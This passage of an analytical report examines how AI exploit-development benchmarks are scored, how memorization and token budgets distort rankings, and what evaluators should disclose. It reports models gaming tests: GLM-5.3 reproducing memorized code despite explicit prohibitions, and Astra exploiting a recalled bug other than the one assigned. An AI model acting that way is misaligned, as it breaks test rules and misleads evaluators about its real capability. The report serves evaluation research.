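The second model looks better on every measure, although it is no better at developing an exploit for a new bug. Comparing the models at equal token budgets wouldn't reveal this, and a low budget would make the problem worse because remembered exploits take the fewest tokens.

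OpenAI warns that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated Astra's ExploitBench result. In one case it describes, Astra received the description and patch for CVE-2023-6702 but failed to build a working exploit for that bug. Astra then recalled a different bug in the same old version of V8, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to achieve arbitrary code execution.

In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding calls this impressive but weaker evidence that Astra can solve an unfamiliar problem, which seems right. Unlike ExploitGym, ExploitBench has no judge to check which bug an exploit used, so the attempt presumably earned full credit. One bug is worth at most 2.4 points, but OpenAI doesn't say how often this happened. Remembering a bug can also raise a score without saving many tokens. Astra worked on the assigned bug first, so this attempt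 probably still used a lot of them.

The clearest measurement of memory comes from a different task. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the Chinese model GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that recalled code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of those runs, the recalled code only supported a finding the model had already made, so fewer than 80% depended on it. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models.

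Cutting off internet access doesn't stop a model from recalling what it learned in training. Telling it not to use memorized code isn't reliable either, since GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced such code in tests that explicitly prohibited it.

A better remedy is to use private programs, or bugs disclosed after the model's training data ends. In a comparison of two companies' models, the bugs have to be disclosed after the later cutoff date. Otherwise, only one model's training data may include a given bug.

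On SRE-Bench, Astra needed only about a quarter of Sol's output tokens when each model had four attempts. The benchmark's 19 programs were developed privately, so memory of public bugs can't explain the difference. At least some of Astra's efficiency therefore seems to be real, although SRE-Bench tests whether a model can understand a program, not whether it can exploit one.

### OpenAI's test on bugs from June to August 2026

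OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on its own version of ExploitBench, which consists of 20 recent high-severity V8 bugs, all disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%.

The fall from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure how much Astra had relied on memory, because the two tests also differ in scoring and targets. The new one gives credit only for arbitrary code execution, and it seems to average the attempts instead of pooling them. It also includes official releases of Chrome. To isolate the effect of memory, OpenAI would have to score the old bugs the same way and check that they were as difficult as the new ones, for example with a model trained before either set became public.

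All published scores on this test are multiples of 0.5%, which would fit 200 attempts, or ten per bug. If so, Astra succeeded 78 times and Sol 11 times, and Sol's successes could have come from as few as two bugs.

OpenAI calls Sol's 5.5% an artifact of the 300-turn limit. Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, and Astra's 39.0% is about three and a half times that score, compared with about seven times the 5.5%. Astra's score is also uncertain. OpenAI gives it as 31.5% in an appendix added to the system card on 22 September, and doesn't explain the difference.

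| Astra | Sol | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.0% | 5.5% | 33.5 points | 7.1 |
| 39.0% | 11.5% | 27.5 points | 3.4 |
| 31.5% | 5.5% | 26.0 points | 5.7 |
| 31.5% | 11.5% | 20.0 points | 2.7 |

The ratio changes so much because Sol's score is close to zero. Twelve more successes for Sol in 200 attempts would be enough to halve the ratio but would shrink the gap by only six points. Twenty bugs is also a very small sample. If a model either always or never succeeds on a given bug, and Sol succeeds only where Astra does, the 27.5-point gap has a margin of about ±20 points. Astra is very probably the better model on these bugs, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

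OpenAI doesn't report Astra's score under the looser limits, so even the lower ratio may compare runs with different limits. If extra turns helped both models by the same proportion, Astra would reach about 82% and the ratio would return to seven. If both gained six percentage points, the ratio would be 3.9. Extra turns may help less on harder bugs. In tests by Kang and colleagues, continuing helped DeepSeek only about half as much on bugs that Mythos Preview hadn't exploited as on bugs it had.

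OpenAI says Astra used far fewer output tokens than Sol on this test, again without giving the counts. Some of the difference may come from runs stopping once they succeed. If successful runs are half as long as failed ones and both models write the same amount per turn, Astra would use 17% fewer tokens at these scores. "Far fewer" suggests a larger difference than that, but readers can't calculate how much larger.

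OpenAI gives no results for other companies' models. The test is internal, so other companies can't run it, though they could build their own from the same public bugs.

OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 bugs may not permit arbitrary code execution under the test's constraints, so the highest possible score is unclear. If 16 do, the maximum is 80% and Astra is about halfway there. If only eight do, the maximum is 40% and Astra has again almost reached it. An evaluator could narrow this range by publishing which bugs each model exploited and asking human experts to attempt the rest.

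Models trained after August 2026 may have seen these bugs, so evaluators will need new ones. Scores on the new set won't be directly comparable with scores on the old one.

### The best scores by late November 2026

Astra still had the highest published scores on ExploitBench and on OpenAI's newer set of bugs. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized version of Astra, had taken the lead on ExploitGym with 48.5%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI published all the scores in this table, including those for its rivals.

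| Model | ExploitBench | June–August bugs | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber | – | – | 48.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% or 31.5% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.7% | 5.5% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% or 11.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | – | 28.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | – | 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 43.4% | 0% | 11.6% |

OpenAI's September ExploitGym runs used an updated version with 869 instances and no internet access, which may be why GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than in July.

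GPT-6 Sol leads GPT-5.6 Sol on the old V8 bugs but not on the new ones. GPT-6 Sol may remember more of the old bugs, but its 3.2-point lead is small enough that it could be due to chance. It also trails on ExploitGym, even though those bugs are public too. The token budget matters more on ExploitGym. OpenAI says GPT-6 Sol does better than GPT-5.6 Sol at similar output-token counts, while GPT-5.6 Sol uses substantially more tokens to reach its higher maximum score.

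GPT-6 Cyber is already close to the maximum score on another test. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that it completed 95% of the tasks on RemoteExploitBench, which covers business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL.

OpenAI has also published a cost per exploit for a large run on the latest Linux kernel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports it as $1,279, including the cost of finding the bugs. In an early run, 20 of 200 claimed successes had used a different bug from the one assigned, so evaluators still need to check which bug an exploit used, even when the bugs are new. No rival model attempted the same kernel, so the figure can't be used to tell which model is cheaper.

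Independent results on private tasks look different. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranks models on 100 private web targets, which they attack without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 5 solved 22, and Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 each. DeepSeek used 6.6 times as many tokens as Opus 5 but cost $33, compared with $923 for Opus 5. The ranking doesn't include Astra. BB Arena also sells such targets for training AI models.

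DeepSeek did much worse on a harder task, reported in Hacktron's *php2shell*. Hacktron gave five models a working exploit for newly disclosed flaws in PHP and asked them to adapt it to a remote server. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 3 hours 28 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 hours 10 minutes. GLM-5.3 failed after more than 20 hours, and DeepSeek and Kimi K3.1 Pro never completed the first step. With only one task, the difference between the two successful times means little.

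An unreleased Anthropic model may already be stronger than Astra. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* reports Anthropic's claim that the model found flaws in Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux and turned them into working exploits. The claim includes no benchmark score or token count, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the tests.

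## What a published comparison should state

A ranking depends on the budget, the prices and the scoring rule, so a reader with a different budget may need to redo it, which takes more information than most evaluators publish. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) checked eight papers on agent benchmarks and found that none reported the cost of running the models in any form. Most also left out the token limit per task and the date of the runs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that without a disclosed and matched budget, a reader can't tell whether an improvement came from a better method or higher spending.

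### The record

These eleven items would let a reader redo most rankings of exploitation results.

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The question asked | The most capable model may not be the best one for a fixed budget |
| Model version and effort setting | Both can change the score and the token use |
| Harness, including how it handles old reasoning and long histories | The same model can cost several times as much in one harness as in another |
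| Safeguards, with counts of refusals and blocks | A blocked attempt looks like a cheap failure |
| Limit per attempt, and how many attempts hit it | If many did, a higher limit might raise the score |
| Attempts per bug, and the scoring rule | A pooled score tends to rise with each extra attempt, and an average doesn't |
| Output, fresh-input and cached tokens over all attempts | Readers can recalculate the cost when prices change |
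| The same three counts over successful attempts | They show whether a model saved tokens on its exploits or on its failures |
| Cost, with the date of the prices | Providers change their prices |
| Time per attempt, and the speed of the service | Some providers sell faster output at a higher price |
| Who ran each model | A company may not know how its rival's model was set up |

### The record for two invented models

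Suppose a university group wants to know which of two models produces exploits more cheaply. It runs both with safety filters off in the same harness, which keeps earlier reasoning and summarizes the history when it reaches 200,000 tokens. Each model attempts each of 40 bugs five times, with a limit of 300 turns per attempt. Its score is the share of its 200 attempts that achieve arbitrary code execution. Costs use prices from 1 November 2026. In the token and cost rows, the figures in brackets cover only successful attempts.

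| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Version and effort | 2.1, "max" | 4.0, "high" |
| Successful attempts | 84 (42%) | 80 (40%) |
| Attempts that hit the 300-turn limit | 96 | 10 |
| Attempts that the model ended itself | 20 | 104 |
| Refusals | 0 | 6 |
| Output tokens | 90M (21M) | 30M (16M) |
| Fresh input tokens | 150M (42M) | 80M (40M) |
| Cached input tokens | 4,000M (1,000M) | 2,200M (940M) |
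| Price per million (output, fresh, cached) | $25, $5, $0.50 | $30, $5, $0.50 |
| Total cost | $5,000 ($1,235) | $2,400 ($1,150) |
| Cost per exploit | $60 | $30 |
| Average time per attempt | 96 minutes | 41 minutes |

The group also resamples the results by bug and finds a 95% range of −5 to +9 points for A's two-point lead.

The data support this claim: "On these 40 bugs, with up to 300 turns per attempt, Model B's exploits cost about half as much as Model A's at November 2026 prices. The test doesn't show which model succeeds more often."

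Model B used a third of Model A's output tokens over all attempts, but a successful attempt took 200,000 output tokens with B and 250,000 with A, and cost about $14 with B and $15 with A. Most of the savings with B came from its giving up sooner on bugs it failed to exploit. These figures therefore don't support the claim that "Model B builds an exploit with a third of the tokens."

The results also don't support the claim "Model B is as capable as Model A." Almost half of A's attempts hit the turn limit, so A might score much higher with 600 turns. B ended more than half of its attempts itself, so it might also do better if the harness asked it to continue.

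A reader can also use the record to answer questions the group didn't ask. For example, if B's provider doubled its prices, B's cost per exploit would rise to $60 and its advantage would disappear.

### Wording a tie

An evaluator should write "Model B matches Model A" only if the test shows that their scores are nearly equal. Often the test was just too small to separate them. Before testing, the evaluator should decide how large a gap would be unimportant, say five points, and then check that the whole 95% range for the gap lies within that limit. In this test, A's lead could be as large as nine points, so the evaluator should say that the test didn't separate the models.

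A comparison should state the difference in resource use in its own sentence and name the unit, because the ranking can reverse when the unit changes. On BB Arena's private web targets, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each solved 21 of 100. DeepSeek used 9.7 times as many tokens as Grok but cost 92% less ($33 against $399). Calling either model "more efficient" without naming the unit would mislead some readers.

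The choice of unit also matters on more ordinary benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) identifies the models with the best accuracy for their token use and for their cost in dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was among them on three of eight benchmarks by token use, but on only one by cost.

### When a model's token use is unknown

If a model's token use is unknown, the evaluator should write "not reported" in its token and cost cells and leave it out of any efficiency ranking, but can still rank it by score. A guess based on another model's token use would be worse than a missing value, because later readers may mistake it for a measurement and copy it.

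If a model's token use is unpublished, a comparison can still state the break-even cost per attempt. Suppose Model C scored 50% on the same test and its maker published no token counts. C's cost per exploit would be lower than B's $30 if its average attempt cost less than $15. A reader who later learns C's cost per attempt can then complete the comparison.

### What current reports publish

AISI recommends reporting capability as a curve over the compute an agent may use, especially when the score may still be rising. McFadyen and colleagues add that evaluators should document their protocol and compare models over the same wide range of budgets. They also publish how attempts ended, which few evaluators do. On TerminalBench, for example, 34.5% of attempts without feedback ran out of tokens, so readers can see that a higher limit might help there.

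Besides the ExploitBench scores, Lee and Brumley publish diagnostics that give the average cost of an attempt and the average time and turns to reach each tier, with the number of runs behind them. Their main results tables contain no token counts, so a reader can't recalculate the costs at new prices from those tables. They advise putting costs from different benchmarks on a common caching policy before comparing them, which would also require token counts.

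BB Arena's leaderboard gives more of the needed information in one place. It lists each model's effort level, cost, cost per solve, total tokens, time, refusals and share of API calls that succeeded. It leaves 11 configurations unranked because safety refusals stopped them on more than 10 of the 100 targets. This is better than ranking them low, since their scores would be a poor measure of their skill.

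The leaderboard's figures are harder to use because it gives one token total per model, without separating cached input from output, and has no column for attempts that hit a limit. Twelve of the 20 ranked configurations averaged between 24 and 26 minutes per target, which suggests that a time limit stopped many of their attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 10 minutes, so more time would probably help it less than it would help those configurations.

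Cost per solve also doesn't show how many targets a model solved. Tencent's Hy4 Flash has the lowest cost per solve on the board, $1.24, but it solved only nine targets. DeepSeek solved 12 more for an extra $22, or about $1.85 per additional solve, which most buyers would pay.

### Reporting standards

Official guidance on evaluations has grown quickly in 2026, but little of it covers agents' budgets. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends that evaluators report reasoning effort beside the results and document the model version, the provider, the safeguards, the number of trials and how they combined those trials. These items cover about half of the record above.

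However, the document excludes agent evaluations from its scope, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. It refers readers to AISI's work on larger token budgets. It also leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, the question small evaluators most need answered.

The document suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items and keeping 20–30% for the final result. That split would be hard to follow on a small benchmark. ExploitBench has only 41 bugs, so it would leave 8 to 12 for the final score and roughly double the margin of error. An evaluator with so few bugs would do better to tune on bugs from elsewhere.

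The US standards agency, NIST, published a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide covers agents, and according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, one of the guide's three sections concerns analysing and reporting results. Adoption is voluntary, so a company can omit its token counts without breaking any rule.

According to the international network's document, companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to show that their model evaluations are reproducible and that the results are valid, both within the test and beyond it. The reproducibility requirement arguably covers token budgets, because nobody could reproduce an agent's score without knowing its budget. But the requirement doesn't specify which numbers a company should publish.

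Researchers have proposed more specific formats. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to state how they measured the tokens, dollars or time used, and what the figure leaves out. It also asks them to report any difference between the resources planned and those used. Reporting that difference would have alerted readers to the API failures that cut short Gemini's coached runs on ExploitBench.

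*Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a shared data format that can record time and cost as well as scores. In one example, GPT-5.4 reached the same accuracy in two harnesses, Codex and OpenClaw, but Codex was cheaper and faster, which a table of scores alone would not have shown. These formats are the closest match to the record above, though no one is required to use them.

### Objections to publishing this much

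Measuring a full curve can be expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* left out one run of Claude Opus 4.1 because it would have cost about $20,000. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the leaderboard's total cost at $40,000 for 21,730 attempts.

This is a good reason to test fewer budgets, but not to withhold token counts. A harness that tracks spending already has them, so publishing them takes almost no extra work. AISI is also trying to make the curves cheaper to produce. It is working on identifying "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks, and on predicting the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Neither method is ready yet.

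Companies may also want to keep token counts private, since a rival could use them to estimate what a model costs to run. Secrecy achieves little for a model on general sale, because any customer can run the benchmark and read the counts from the bill. Companies have a stronger reason for secrecy with a restricted model such as Mythos Preview, but a company that advertises a token ratio has already disclosed some of this information. It could let an outside evaluator check the counts and publish rounded totals.

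The third objection is that cost figures help attackers choose a model. This is a real concern, since a list of the cheapest models per solve is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. But attackers can cheaply compare models themselves. DeepSeek's entire BB Arena run cost $33, and an attacker could spend the same amount testing it on their own targets. Defenders and governments need the figures to judge who can afford an attack. McFadyen and colleagues similarly note that results at low budgets show what attackers with few resources could do.

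Publishing costs for individual bugs requires more care, especially if some users haven't installed the fixes. The evaluator can replace the bugs' names with random labels. Readers could still resample the results by bug and calculate a margin of error, but they couldn't look up which bug was cheapest to exploit.

### What a small evaluator can do

Scores at two or three token limits are enough to show whether a ranking depends on the limit. The evaluator needs only one set of runs, at the highest limit they can afford, because those runs also give the scores at lower limits. In this invented example, two models each attempt 30 bugs twice.

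| Limit per attempt | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| 5M tokens | 9 of 60 (15%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| 10M tokens | 15 of 60 (25%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| 20M tokens | 21 of 60 (35%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |

The last row alone would show a tie. With all three rows, the evaluator can report that E did better at 5 million tokens and that D was still improving at 20 million. The evaluator shouldn't claim that D would beat E at 40 million, because D's curve could flatten anywhere beyond the last point.

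The price of such a test depends mostly on the models. Sixty attempts would cost over $12,000 at Mythos Preview's average on ExploitBench, but only about $200 at the $3.36 per run that Kang and colleagues paid when they kept DeepSeek working. An evaluator who can't afford 60 attempts should usually cut repeated attempts before cutting bugs. One attempt at each of 30 bugs gives a more precise average than two attempts at each of 15, although it doesn't show how reliably a model succeeds on the same bug.

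A few trial runs can prevent an expensive mistake. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises starting with a small subset and comparing the results with published scores, because a provider may be serving a degraded version of the model. The trial also shows how many attempts hit the limit. If nearly all of them do, the evaluator would learn more from testing fewer bugs with a higher limit than from running the full set at the original one.
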